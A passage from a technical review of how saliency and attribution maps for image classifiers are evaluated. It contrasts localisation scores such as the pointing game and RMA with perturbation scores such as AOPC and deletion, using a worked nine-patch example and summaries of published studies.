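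A map can beat a random order by a wide margin without containing any information about the model. Rieger and Hansen also tested a Sobel filter, which marks edges in the picture without using the network. On a network that classifies skin diseases, the filter had an IROF score of 30.3, against 19.2 for random segments, 25.7 for gradient maps and 29.2 for Integrated Gradients. The filter presumably beat the random order because edges tend to lie on things that matter. Rieger and Hansen caution that they had fine-tuned this network on a small dataset, and on ImageNet every method except LIME beat the filter.

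### Normalized AOPC

A random baseline shows what a useless map would score, but not how high a good one could score. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2025) show in *Normalized AOPC* that the highest and lowest attainable scores depend on the model. They use four small functions, each with four inputs and an output of 1 when every input is 1. Two add the inputs with different weights. The other two join the inputs in pairs, with an OR that needs either member of the pair or an AND that needs both. The table gives the highest and lowest scores they found and the average over all 24 orders of the inputs. In calculating AOPC, they leave out the zero term and divide by the number of inputs.

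| Function | Lowest AOPC | Average order | Highest AOPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0.4x₄ | 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.75 |
| 0.1x₂ + 0.7x₃ + 0.2x₄ | 0.35 | 0.625 | 0.90 |
| 0.7(x₁ OR x₂) + 0.3(x₃ OR x₄) | 0.325 | 0.417 | 0.60 |
| 0.7(x₁ AND x₂) + 0.3(x₃ AND x₄) | 0.65 | 0.833 | 0.925 |

For the first function, the best order removes x₄, x₂, x₁ and x₃. The cumulative drops in output are 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, which average 0.75. The second function depends mostly on x₃, so its output falls by 0.7 at the first step and the average is 0.90. Both orders come from correct relevances, and the scores differ only because the first function spreads its reliance over more inputs. Dividing by the original score, as IROF does, would not remove the difference, since both functions start at 1.

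With OR, removing one member of a pair changes nothing, so the first removal has no effect even in the best order. With AND, removing either member loses the pair's whole contribution. The worst possible map of the AND function therefore scores higher than the best possible map of the OR function.

Normalized AOPC places each score between its own limits:

Normalized AOPC = (AOPC − lowest) / (highest − lowest).

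This is the version in Edin and colleagues' algorithm. The paper's displayed equation instead subtracts the highest score in the numerator, which must be a misprint because the best map would then score 0.

Edin and colleagues find the exact limits by trying every order of removing words, which is only practical for very short texts. Twelve words can be removed in 479 million orders, although storing results would avoid much of the work, since only 4,096 sets of words can be missing. For longer texts they use beam search, which builds the order one word at a time and keeps only the best B partial orders at each step. B = 5 was enough for most datasets, but a set of news articles needed B = 1,000. They suspect that some words in those articles matter only in combination, so a narrow search discards the right order too early.

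The idea comes from *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022), which used beam search to produce explanations. Even when the search kept only one partial order, it beat LIME on comprehensiveness and sufficiency and was more than ten times faster. The paper concludes that anyone who accepts these two scores as measures of quality has no reason to use another method. This can also be read as a warning about the scores, since a method can do well on them by searching directly for explanations that score highly.

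Edin and colleagues applied their normalisation to twelve language models and several attribution methods. On short Yelp reviews, the highest attainable AOPC averaged about 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be close to the maximum for the first and poor for the second. Normalisation reversed some comparisons between models. With DecompX, an attribution method for transformers, one model's comprehensiveness on these reviews rose from 0.61 to 0.69 and another's from 0.51 to 0.84.

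Rankings of attribution methods for the same model changed much less than rankings of models. Edin and colleagues measured this with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely. For comprehensiveness on longer texts, the correlation between rankings before and after normalisation was between 0.81 and 0.99 for methods, and between 0.25 and 0.93 for models. For sufficiency, model rankings changed more than method rankings on four of the five datasets and did not change on the fifth. The smaller change in method rankings makes sense because, for a single model and input, normalisation only shifts and stretches the scores, which keeps their order. The order of scores averaged over several inputs can still change, since each input has its own limits.

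Edin and colleagues recommend normalising AOPC before comparing models or interpreting a score on its own, and they list eleven earlier studies that compared models without normalising. Their experiments cover only text. By their estimate, beam search takes about B × N² runs of the model for N features, so an image divided into 196 patches would need roughly 190,000 runs with B = 5. For images, a random baseline needs far fewer runs, but it does not give the upper limit.

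### What the scores assume

Perturbation scores assume that altering a region removes information and adds none. Petsiuk and colleagues' balloon is one counterexample. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) points out more generally that the masked area can itself have an informative shape if the picture's content determines which pixels to mask. If a map precisely outlines a dog, masking those pixels could leave a black silhouette that the classifier may still recognise as a dog. The target score then stays high and the map gets a low AOPC, even if the network did use the whole dog. Masking can also fail to remove information. A black patch over a black nose changes nothing, so the test can't detect that the network relied on the nose.

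The scores also assume that the model's output is still meaningful when the picture has been altered. Sundararajan and colleagues' objection about unfamiliar pictures applies here, and it is why some researchers retrain the model on altered pictures before testing it. Normalisation doesn't remove this problem, because the search for the highest and lowest scores also uses altered pictures.

Finally, perturbation scores assume that the combinations of regions they test are enough to capture how regions work together. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that occlusion measures only a patch's contribution to the complete picture and ignores all other combinations. AOPC does better because earlier regions stay altered when the next one is altered, but it still tests only one sequence of combinations. With 100 regions, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets of altered regions, and a full run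 tests 101 of them, including the original image.

This can mislead, as the earlier fire-engine picture shows. If either of the two engines is enough for the label, covering one doesn't change the target score, and then covering the other lowers it. Deletion Correlation would pair the whole drop with the engine covered second, although both contributed equally. A map that ranks one engine first and the other last would get a very low AOPC.

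## How can one map do well on one score and badly on the other?

We have no correct map to compare against for real networks, so this section uses a constructed example. The model is a one-line formula, which lets us see what it uses and calculate every score by hand.

### A picture of nine patches

The picture has nine patches. Four of them, o1 to o4, show the object and form the mask. One patch, b, is background that the model uses, and the other four are inert, meaning that the model ignores them. Each patch has the value 1 if it is present and 0 if we remove it. The target score is

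Model 1: f = 0.5b + 0.3 max(o1, o2) + 0.2 o3.

For example, o1 and o2 might be a wolf's two ears, o3 its muzzle, o4 its back and b the snow behind it. The full picture scores 1.0, and half of that comes from the snow. One ear adds the same 0.3 as both together, because "max" takes the larger of the two values. The wolf's back doesn't affect the score, even though it is part of the object.

Here are two attribution maps for this picture:

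| Patch | Map A | Map B |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| o2 | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| o3 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| o4 | 0.18 | 0 |
| b | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| Each inert patch | 0.01 | 0 |

The relevances in each map add up to 1, so the RMA, the share of relevance inside the mask, is the sum over o1 to o4. The RMA is 0.92 for Map A and 0.50 for Map B. A uniform map would get 4/9, or 0.444, so Map B scores only slightly higher than a map with no information. The RRA, the share of the top four patches that lie in the mask, is 1.0 for Map A and 0.75 for Map B, whose top four include b. Map A passes the pointing game and Map B fails it.

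Yet Map B is the more accurate map of this model. One way to check is with Shapley values, which average what each patch adds over every order of restoring the patches. Restoring b always adds 0.5, and restoring o3 always adds 0.2. Whichever of o1 and o2 is restored first adds 0.3 and the other adds nothing, so each averages 0.15. Map B has these values, apart from a shift of 0.01 between o1 and o2 to avoid a tie. Other methods might divide the 0.3 differently, but it is hard to see how a correct map could give b less relevance than o4, as Map A does.

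### Removing the patches one by one

To compute AOPC, the average fall in the target score, we remove the four most relevant patches in order (L = 4).

| Step | Map A removes | Target score | Fall | Map B removes | Target score | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing | 1.0 | 0 | nothing | 1.0 | 0 |
| 1 | o1 | 1.0 | 0 | b | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | o2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | o3 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 3 | o3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | o1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
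| 4 | o4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | o2 | 0 | 1.0 |

Map A has an AOPC of 1.3/5 = 0.26, and Map B has an AOPC of 2.9/5 = 0.58. No other order of removal scores higher than 0.58 in four steps.

For comparison, suppose we remove patches at random. After k removals, b is gone with probability k/9, and so is o3. Both o1 and o2 are gone with probability k(k − 1)/72. The expected fall is therefore

0.7 × k/9 + 0.3 × k(k − 1)/72,

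which averages 0.172 over k = 0 to 4. Map A beats this, as it should, since three of its top four patches do matter. What it misses is the snow. If we keep only its top four patches, the target score is 0.5, whereas Map B's top four give the full 1.0.

So Map A does better on the localisation scores and Map B does better on AOPC, although none of the scores contains a mistake. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, also distinguish agreement with an annotation from dependence on the annotated region.

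An attribution method could produce something like Map A without detecting that the model uses the object. The 2024 review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* describes a classifier that calls a husky a wolf because of snow in the background. Some methods, such as Guided Backpropagation, partly reconstruct the input picture, so their maps can still highlight the husky. Such a map would pass a localisation test without showing that the snow caused the error.

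The two scores can disagree even more sharply on real maps than they do on Map A. *endoExplain* (2026) compared Grad-CAM and four related methods on 1,000 colonoscopy images. Eigen-CAM overlapped the lesions best, with a mean IoU of 0.269, but deleting the regions it marked raised the target logit by 0.192 on average.

That cannot happen in the nine-patch example, where removing a patch never raises the target score. Image classifiers don't always follow that rule. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) gives the example of a small set of pixels that a network labels "ladybug". Adding 20 more pixels from the same picture changes the label to "adolescent newt (eft)", although the network labels the whole picture "ladybug".

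### Changing only the model

Now suppose that the model doesn't use the snow at all:

Model 2: f = 0.6 max(o1, o2) + 0.4 o3.

We keep the same picture, mask and maps. Removing patches in Map A's order gives falls of 0, 0.6, 1.0 and 1.0, so its AOPC is 2.6/5, or 0.52. In Map B's order, the first removal is wasted on b, and the falls are 0, 0.4, 0.4 and 1.0, so its AOPC is 0.36.

| | RMA | RRA | AOPC, Model 1 | AOPC, Model 2 |
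|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A | 0.92 | 1.0 | 0.26 | 0.52 |
| Map B | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.36 |

Map A now has the best result on every score. Its relevances are the same as before, but they describe Model 2 much better than they described Model 1. The localisation scores could not reflect this improvement because they ignore the model's output.

Holding the maps fixed is artificial, because a good attribution method would produce a new map for the new model, and the RMA would change with it. The Shapley values for Model 2 are 0.3 for o1, 0.3 for o2 and 0.4 for o3, which gives an RMA of 1.0. For Model 1, they give an RMA of 0.50. The two maps' AOPCs are almost equal, at 0.56 and 0.58, and each is the highest that its model allows. Two maps can therefore be equally accurate and have very different RMAs, because only one of the models uses the background.

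AOPC is not always comparable across models. Edin and colleagues found that its limits differ between models, and *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* warns that changing only a model's calibration (how closely its probabilities match how often it is right) can change deletion scores. The comparison here is fairly safe because the two models' highest attainable scores are so close.

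### Changing only the sizes of the relevances

Suppose we make Map B for Model 1 flatter but keep the order of its patches, so that b gets 0.28, o3 0.27, o1 0.23 and o2 0.22. The deletion steps don't change, so the AOPC stays at 0.58. The RRA also stays at 0.75, but the RMA rises from 0.50 to 0.72.

The flattened version of Map B has a higher RMA because it understates the background, which also makes it less accurate. The snow contributes 2.5 times as much as the muzzle. The original map shows that ratio exactly, but the flattened map gives them almost the same relevance. Gomez and colleagues call a map perfectly calibrated when the ratio between any two relevances equals the ratio between the effects of those two parts on the target score, so flattening Map B makes its calibration worse.

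A map that ranks b first, then o3, o1 and o2, and is zero elsewhere can have any RMA between 0 and 0.75, but its AOPC is always 0.58. RMA doesn't show whether the attribution sizes are wrong either, because it compares them only with the mask.

AOPC tests only the ranking of the relevances. Whether their sizes should count depends on how one reads the map. Shanklin and colleagues point out that a list of relevances can be taken as a prediction of how much the target score will change, as a ranking, or as a way to select a few important features.

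Magnitude Aligned Scoring, a perturbation score that *FRInGe* (2026) uses in its evaluation, does take the sizes into account. It considers how much of the total relevance remains after each deletion, alongside how much of the classifier's confidence remains. We can make a simple version of this comparison for Map B:

| After removing | Target score | Relevance left, original Map B | Relevance left, flattened Map B |
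|---|---|---|---|
| b | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| o3 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| o1 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| o2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The original map matches the target score at every step except the third, where the remaining ear compensates for the removed one. The flattened map overestimates the remaining score after each of the first two steps.

*On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2024) criticises AOPC and similar scores for ignoring the sizes of the attribution values and for removing pixels cumulatively. The least relevant tenth of the picture is removed only after everything else, so the test never directly compares the effect of removing it with that of removing the most relevant tenth.

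The Salience-guided Faithfulness Coefficient (SaCo) ranks the pixels by relevance, splits them into equal-sized groups and removes each group separately. It then compares every pair of groups. If removing the more relevant group lowers the target score at least as much as removing the other, SaCo adds the difference in their relevance to a running total. Otherwise, it subtracts the difference. Dividing the total by the sum of all the differences gives a score between −1 and 1.

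Wu and colleagues tested ten attribution methods on three vision transformers, networks that process a picture as a sequence of patches. SaCo's rank correlations with AOPC and three other perturbation scores were 0.18 to 0.22, while the average correlation among those four scores was 0.48. So even scores that all run the model on altered pictures often disagree.

However, SaCo would not detect the flattening. If each patch is its own group, both versions of Map B get a perfect score of 1, because no patch has a smaller effect than one ranked below it. The attribution sizes only determine how much each pair counts, which makes no difference when every pair is in the right order.

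### When one feature can stand in for another

Map A's first deletion step removes o1, and the target score stays at 1.0. This makes o1 look unimportant, but only because o2 can replace it, which is the same redundancy as with the two fire engines. Removing both o1 and o2 lowers the score by 0.3.

*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) illustrates the problem with a small network whose output rises with the sum of two inputs until it reaches 1, then stays at 1. When both inputs are 1, setting either to 0 leaves the output unchanged, and the gradient is zero for both. Occlusion and plain gradient maps therefore give neither input any relevance.

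The fall still appears in AOPC, but one step late, after o2 is removed too. To measure the effect of this delay, we can replace 0.3 max(o1, o2) in Model 1 with 0.15 o1 + 0.15 o2. The Shapley values stay the same, but each ear now has its own effect. Map A's AOPC rises from 0.26 to 0.29 and Map B's from 0.58 to 0.61. Redundancy therefore lowers both scores by 0.03 and doesn't contribute to the gap between the maps, which comes from the snow.

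AOPC drops further when more patches can substitute for one another. Suppose any one of four object patches is enough for the model's full score, so f = max(o1, o2, o3, o4). A map that spreads its relevance evenly over the object has an RMA of 1.0. The first three removals have no effect and the fourth lowers the model's score to 0, so the map's AOPC is 1.0/5, or 0.20. If the model instead averages the four patches, its score has fallen by 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0 after successive removals, and the same map gets an AOPC of 0.50.

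The map is equally accurate for both models, because each patch has a Shapley value of 0.25 in both. With the redundant model, no order of removal gives an AOPC above 0.20, and if the test stopped after three patches, every map would have an AOPC of 0. An accurate map can therefore have a high localisation score and a low AOPC even when the model uses only the object.

Some image classifiers have this kind of redundancy. In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) divided each of 50,000 ImageNet photographs into a 7 by 7 grid and searched for minimal sets of patches that, shown alone, gave a VGG network at least 90% of its original confidence. For 80% of the photographs, ten patches or fewer were enough.

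In the widest search, about 18% of the photographs had two or more such sets with no patch in common, and about 31% did if two sets could share one patch. The paper also reports an average of about two separate sets per photograph, which does not fit these percentages, so the exact frequency is uncertain. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) gives about 30% for 5,000 photographs when sets may share one patch.

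The amount of redundancy also depends on the network. In *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022) ran a similar search on 13 networks. The average number of sufficient sets per photograph ranged from 6.8 for a ResNet-50 to 12.6 for LeViT-256. LeViT-256's sets must often overlap, since they average 5.5 patches each and the grid has only 49.

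Jiang and colleagues call a network "disjunctive" if it can recognise an object from any of several small sets of patches. They call it "compositional" if it combines evidence from many patches and loses confidence gradually as they are removed. We expect a disjunctive network to keep its target score longer during deletion than a compositional one, at least if deleting the map's top patches leaves one of the sufficient sets intact.

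Redundancy can distort localisation scores too, because it affects the maps. For Model 1, occlusion assigns a relevance of 0.5 to b, 0.2 to o3 and zero to every other patch. The RMA is 0.2/0.7, or 0.29, which is worse than a uniform map's 0.444, even though the object supplies half of the target score.

Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues (2026), in *TempShap*, measured this effect in a forecasting model with two nearly identical inputs (correlation 0.98). Removing one input at a time credited the pair with only 50% of the accuracy lost when both were removed, while Shapley values credited it with 104%. At a correlation of 0.20, the difference between the methods was well within the noise.

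Zhao and colleagues also deleted inputs from real data in the order each method ranked them. When they replaced the deleted inputs with the mean, Shapley values produced a better deletion score than one-at-a-time removal in 26 of 27 runs. That advantage did not hold when they estimated the deleted inputs from the remaining ones, and they caution that Shapley rankings are not generally the best order for deletion.

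A different kind of method may mark only one of the substitutes. *Do Explanations Explain?* (2022) tested attribution methods on inputs with two patches, either of which alone was enough to produce the full output. Extremal Perturbation, which looks for the smallest region that preserves the output, usually marked only one. Most of the other methods marked both, but according to the paper, some may have done so only because they mark everything.

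Redundancy can even make perturbation scores disagree with each other. In a four-feature example from Shanklin and colleagues, the target score starts at 20. Removing the third feature alone lowers it by 2 and removing the fourth alone lowers it by 1, but removing both lowers it by 19. One of the three maps they compare gives each feature a relevance equal to the drop in score when only that feature is removed. That map has a perfect infidelity of 0 when the test perturbs one feature at a time. But it ranks the third and fourth features last, and it does worst of the three on both comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

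The constructed examples isolate three causes of disagreement. First, localisation scores compare the map with the mask, while perturbation scores test it against the model. Second, RMA uses the sizes of the relevances, while AOPC uses only their order. Third, one feature can substitute for another. All three causes arise even though the formulas in these examples give a sensible output for every combination of patches, which a real network may not do.

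## What happens when both kinds of score are applied in the same study?

In the nine-patch example, we could change either the model or the maps and keep the other fixed. Studies of real networks divide in much the same way. Some use one attribution method on two models to test whether a new way of training gives better maps. Most use several attribution methods on one model to decide which method to choose. A gap between localisation and perturbation scores is harder to interpret in the first kind of study, because both the model and the map have changed.

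### Two models, one attribution method

In October 2026, Akter and colleagues published a test of a training method called Contrastive Grad-CAM Consistency (CGC). CGC rewards a network for predicting the right label, as ordinary training does, but also for producing consistent Grad-CAM maps. When a picture is flipped or cropped, its map should flip or crop in the same way, and should match the original map better than it matches the maps of other pictures. Training uses no tumour masks, so a gain in localisation would be a side effect.

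The data were 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients, each with one of three kinds of brain tumour. Radiologists had outlined the tumours. Akter and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to identify the kind of tumour, once with ordinary training and once with CGC. They split the patients into five groups and tested on each group in turn, so no patient had slices in both the training and test sets. The table gives averages and standard deviations over the five test groups.

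| | Ordinary training | CGC |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93.63 ± 1.91% | 94.87 ± 1.56% |
| Pointing game | 27.24 ± 3.76% | 36.02 ± 4.00% |
| RMA | 11.17 ± 1.60% | 18.01 ± 2.70% |
| Insertion AUC (higher is better) | 0.73 ± 0.06 | 0.78 ± 0.07 |
| Deletion AUC (lower is better) | 0.36 ± 0.07 | 0.41 ± 0.07 |
| IROF (higher is better) | 0.57 ± 0.04 | 0.57 ± 0.07 |

Both localisation scores rose by more than two standard deviations. One perturbation score improved and another got worse, both by less than one standard deviation, and the third stayed the same. The study therefore shows a clear gain in localisation without a consistent gain in faithfulness, which is also how Akter and colleagues read it. It doesn't show that CGC made the maps less faithful.

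Insertion and deletion AUC both rose by 0.05, so the difference between them is 0.37 for both networks. We would expect this if the CGC network gives the right class a higher probability on partly blank pictures, whichever pixels are missing. The paper doesn't test this explanation, but an older study found a strong effect of the same kind.

Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues (2022), in *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?*, compared ordinary image classifiers with adversarially trained ones, which learn from pictures altered slightly to fool them. The adversarially trained networks consistently did better on deletion and worse on insertion. They were also less confident, with average probabilities of 0.41 to 0.66, against 0.78 to 0.90 for the ordinary networks. Across networks, average confidence correlated with average deletion AUC at 0.88. A network that starts from a low probability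 has a low curve whichever map is used, which helps it on deletion and hurts it on insertion. The researchers therefore advise against using either score to compare networks that differ in confidence.

That warning applies to some of their results, where the two families of score appear to conflict sharply. AlexNet, the oldest of the five architectures they tested, had the best deletion scores and the worst scores on both localisation tests. But its two versions also had the lowest average confidence, so its deletion scores may be weak evidence about its maps.

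The brain tumour study is also limited to one dataset, one architecture, one attribution method and one random seed, so its standard deviations reflect differences between patients but not between training runs. Akter and colleagues didn't measure the consistency of the maps, which CGC is designed to improve. For pituitary tumours, both networks were more than 94% accurate even though the map's peak lay inside the tumour less than 13% of the time. This isn't necessarily a fault in the maps, since earlier work had shown that information outside the tumour can predict its type in this dataset.

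Another study from October 2026, *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification* (Kibria and Lafond, 2026), compares two kinds of training, using more data and more seeds. Kibria and Lafond started with a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet. They trained one copy to name 200 bird species and another to help a language model caption the same photographs. The captions described the bird but not its species or the background. They then gave both copies the same further training in naming species, and the copies reached similar accuracies of 85.7% and 84.7%.

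Kibria and Lafond made maps with attention rollout, which combines the transformer's attention weights across layers, and with a version that also uses gradients. They then masked patches with the median colour, starting from the most relevant patches in one test and the least relevant in the other. They report the share of relevance on the background, which is one minus the RMA. The table shows the results for the gradient version. The last column, the Symmetric Relevance Gain, is the difference between the two AUCs.

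| Pictures and network | First training | RMA | Most relevant first (lower is better) | Least relevant first (higher is better) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | Labels | 0.315 | 0.176 | 0.772 | 0.595 |
| Birds | Captions | 0.386 | 0.133 | 0.705 | 0.572 |
| Birds, larger network | Labels | 0.347 | 0.143 | 0.769 | 0.626 |
| Birds, larger network | Captions | 0.406 | 0.127 | 0.712 | 0.585 |
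| Cats and dogs | Labels | 0.472 | 0.375 | 0.774 | 0.400 |
| Cats and dogs | Captions | 0.521 | 0.312 | 0.757 | 0.445 |

Training on captions raised the RMA and improved the most-relevant-first score every time. Kibria and Lafond take the second result as a sign of better faithfulness, but captions also made the least-relevant-first score worse. The networks trained on captions lost confidence sooner whichever patches were masked first, so part of the apparent gain may be a general sensitivity to masking. Labels did better on birds, and captions did better on cats and dogs, when measured by the difference between the two curves. Plain attention rollout gives the same pattern for the smaller network.

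The bird results come from 8,646 paired comparisons over three seeds, so the differences are unlikely to be due to chance, but they are harder to interpret. When RMA rises after a change in training, the network may rely more on the object, or the attribution method may put more relevance on the object even though the network relies on the same things as before. Gaya-Morey and colleagues argue that localisation depends mainly on the network, so localisation scores are better suited to comparing trained networks than to comparing attribution methods. That would hold if the attribution method were equally accurate for both networks, which is hard to check.

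### Several attribution methods, one model

If the model stays the same, differences in confidence between networks can't affect the comparison. Most studies of this kind date from 2022 to 2024. They usually report each method's average scores but not how well the resulting rankings agree. We can calculate that from the averages with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Below, a positive correlation always means that methods that do well on one score tend to do well on the other.

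The two kinds of score agree most clearly in a study of electrocardiograms. Suh and colleagues trained a network to detect two kinds of premature heartbeat in recordings of about eight seconds, and compared 11 attribution methods. The localisation mask covered the abnormal beats. For the perturbation score, they replaced the values in each altered window with their mean, then measured the area between the least-relevant-first and most-relevant-first curves.

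| | IoU | Pointing game | Perturbation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.485 | 0.705 | 0.888 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.224 | 0.684 | 0.885 |
| LRP | 0.138 | 0.225 | 0.384 |
| Random map | 0.109 | 0.186 | 0.004 |

Over the 11 methods, the perturbation score has a rank correlation of 0.80 with IoU and 0.78 with the pointing game, and Grad-CAM came first on all three. Two methods have identical results to four decimal places, so one may be a duplicate, but dropping it hardly changes the correlation with IoU.

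The two kinds of score are unusually likely to agree on this task. A recording gets an abnormal label because it contains an abnormal beat, and its other beats are normal. Suh and colleagues also tested only on recordings that the network classified correctly with a probability above 90%. The network therefore almost has to use the masked beats, though it may also compare them with their neighbours. Even here, the gaps between attribution methods differ in size from one score to the other. Grad-CAM's IoU is more than twice that of Integrated Gradients, while their perturbation scores are nearly equal.

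Results on ordinary photographs are less clear. *On the Coherency of Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Explanations* (Vandersmissen and Oramas, 2023) compared eight methods on ImageNet. One of its perturbation scores was ROAD (remove and debias), a version of deletion that fills in removed pixels from their neighbours so that the shape of the removed region reveals less information. Lower ROAD scores are better.

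| | Pointing game | ROAD |
|---|---|---|
| AdaSISE | 92.8% | 0.166 |
| RISE | 91.9% | 0.170 |
| SmoothGrad | 89.5% | 0.447 |
| Grad-CAM | 86.3% | 0.201 |
| Occlusion | 83.7% | 0.238 |
| TAME | 83.3% | 0.206 |
| Integrated Gradients | 81.7% | 0.292 |
| LRP | 80.3% | 0.199 |

AdaSISE, which is related to RISE but uses the network's own feature maps as masks, came first both in the pointing game and on ROAD. The rank correlation over all eight methods is only 0.38, but it rises to 0.94 without SmoothGrad and LRP. SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of the picture, came third in the pointing game and last on ROAD, while LRP came last in the pointing game and third on ROAD.

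Vandersmissen and Oramas report details that help explain both exceptions. Several of LRP's maps for a ResNet-50 had strong relevance around the edges of the picture, which can cause a miss. SmoothGrad's maps were very sparse. When Vandersmissen and Oramas blurred them, the ROAD score improved from 0.447 to 0.185, which is third place, while pointing-game accuracy only fell from 89.5% to 89.0%. Blurring Integrated Gradients' maps improved its ROAD score to 0.213. With both sets of maps blurred, the rank correlation rises to 0.69. The disagreement therefore came more from how scattered the relevance was at the scale of single pixels than from which part of the picture it marked.

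Nourelahi and colleagues also found that the two kinds of score broadly agreed on ImageNet. Averaged over ten networks, Grad-CAM and RISE were among the best three of eight attribution methods on the pointing game, an IoU test, insertion and deletion. Meaningful Perturbation, which searches for a small blur that lowers the target class's score, was the worst on average.

The two kinds of score had different winners in the video study by Gaya-Morey and colleagues, which compared ten methods on three networks that recognise actions. Two of the methods couldn't run on one network, TimeSformer. Video LIME had the best deletion and insertion scores on all three networks but never won the pointing game. On TPN, for example, Video SOS, which slides a blurred block through the video, got 53% in the pointing game against 33% for Video LIME. Its deletion AUC was much worse, at 0.258 against 0.150.

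That contrast is weaker than it looks. Only 30 of the videos had bounding boxes, so 53% is 16 hits and 33% is 10. The choice of localisation score also matters a great deal, as these rank correlations with deletion AUC show:

| Network | Deletion and average IoU | Deletion and pointing game |
|---|---|---|
| TANet | 0.67 | 0.21 |
| TPN | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| TimeSformer | 0.62 | −0.01 |

Video LIME had the highest average IoU on TANet and TPN, so the two kinds of score agree on the best method for those networks. Video SOS won the pointing game on TPN but had the lowest average IoU on every network. The two localisation scores therefore disagree with each other at least as much as either disagrees with deletion. These correlations are rough because the deletion scores also cover 60 videos without boxes.

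In one climate science study, the mask itself is in doubt. Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023), in *Finding the right XAI method*, trained networks to identify the decade from a simulated map of the year's average temperatures. Their mask was a rectangle over the North Atlantic, where a patch of cooling is a recognised sign of climate change. They rescaled every score so that a random attribution map gets 0 and a perfect one gets 1.

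For a simple fully connected network, the most faithful methods were Integrated Gradients, gradient times input, and a version of LRP that keeps both positive and negative contributions. Their faithfulness scores reached about 0.6. A version of LRP that keeps only positive contributions localised best but scored at most 0.42 for faithfulness. For a convolutional network, FusionGrad localised best. It averages gradient maps while adding noise to both the input and the network, and it belongs to a group of gradient methods that generally did worse on ROAD.

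The best method differed between the families on both networks, but no method scored above 0.33 on localisation on either network. Bommer and colleagues suggest that the rectangle may have the wrong size or position, or that the network may not have learned to use that region. If so, the localisation ranking is weak evidence of which method is better. They don't report a rank correlation.

In *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, the most recent comparison of methods, Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) built a detector for AI-generated photographs in product reviews. They tested it on 200 photographs in which an AI tool had changed one region, and used the region the tool was asked to change as the mask. They scored 17 maps by how far their AOPC exceeded that of a random map, with blur as the replacement. Two of the 17, a blob in the centre and a map of the picture's edges, were controls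 made without using the detector.

| Map | AOPC above random | RMA | Pointing game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.176 | 0.287 | 0.605 |
| Attention rollout | 0.159 | 0.195 | 0.420 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.119 | 0.207 | 0.170 |
| Grad-CAM++ | −0.002 | 0.161 | 0.205 |
| Edge control | 0.015 | 0.252 | 0.650 |
| Centre control | 0.037 | 0.216 | 0.560 |

Methods that score well on localisation also tend to score well on faithfulness in this study. Kuturin and colleagues write that faithfulness follows none of the localisation orderings, but this is true only of the exact orders. We exclude the two controls and RISE, whose localisation scores rest on only five maps. Over the other 14 methods, the rank correlation of AOPC is 0.75 with RMA, 0.73 with the pointing game and 0.65 with a third localisation score, pixel average precision, which measures how well a map ranks the pixels in the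 mask above the others. Occlusion is the best of the 14 on AOPC, RMA and the pointing game.

Adding the two controls lowers the correlations to 0.60, 0.38 and 0.39. The edge map beats all 14 methods in the pointing game, but neither control does clearly better than a random map on AOPC.

The two kinds of score disagreed even more on an earlier version of the detector, which called 96 of 100 edited photographs real. No map of that version beat a random map on AOPC, because AOPC needs a target score that responds to changes in the picture, and the earlier detector's score hardly did. The team's method, which combines three region-based maps, still located the edits about equally well on both versions, with a pixel average precision of about 0.48 on each.

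### Single maps

Scores that agree on average across methods can still disagree about individual maps. Nourelahi and colleagues pooled the maps from all their networks, methods and pictures and correlated every pair of scores. The two localisation scores had a rank correlation of 0.82 with each other. Their correlations with insertion AUC were 0.18 and 0.08, and with deletion AUC −0.10 and −0.09. Lower deletion AUC is better, so all four values indicate agreement, but it is weak.

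Vandersmissen and Oramas calculated their correlations separately for each method on a single network. Pictures on which a method scored a hit in the pointing game had slightly worse insertion scores on average, with correlations of −0.13 to −0.22. With deletion and ROAD, the correlations ranged from −0.13 to 0.09. They conclude that the pointing game is a poor way to judge explanations. The correlations show that a hit on one picture barely predicts that map's perturbation score, but not that the pointing game ranks methods badly. Average pointing-game and perturbation scores rank the methods fairly similarly, except for SmoothGrad and LRP.

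Differences between pictures can explain how both results hold at once. Suppose that on an easy picture, a good map gets a deletion AUC of 0.50 and a bad map gets 0.60, where lower is better. On a hard picture, the same two methods get 0.10 and 0.20. The good map scores better on both pictures, but the bad map of the hard picture scores much better than the good map of the easy one. If we pool the four maps, most of the variation comes from the pictures. Nourelahi and colleagues found that this effect is large, with a correlation of 0.78 between the network's confidence on a picture and the deletion AUC. Averaging each method's scores over the same set of pictures removes this effect from the comparison between methods.

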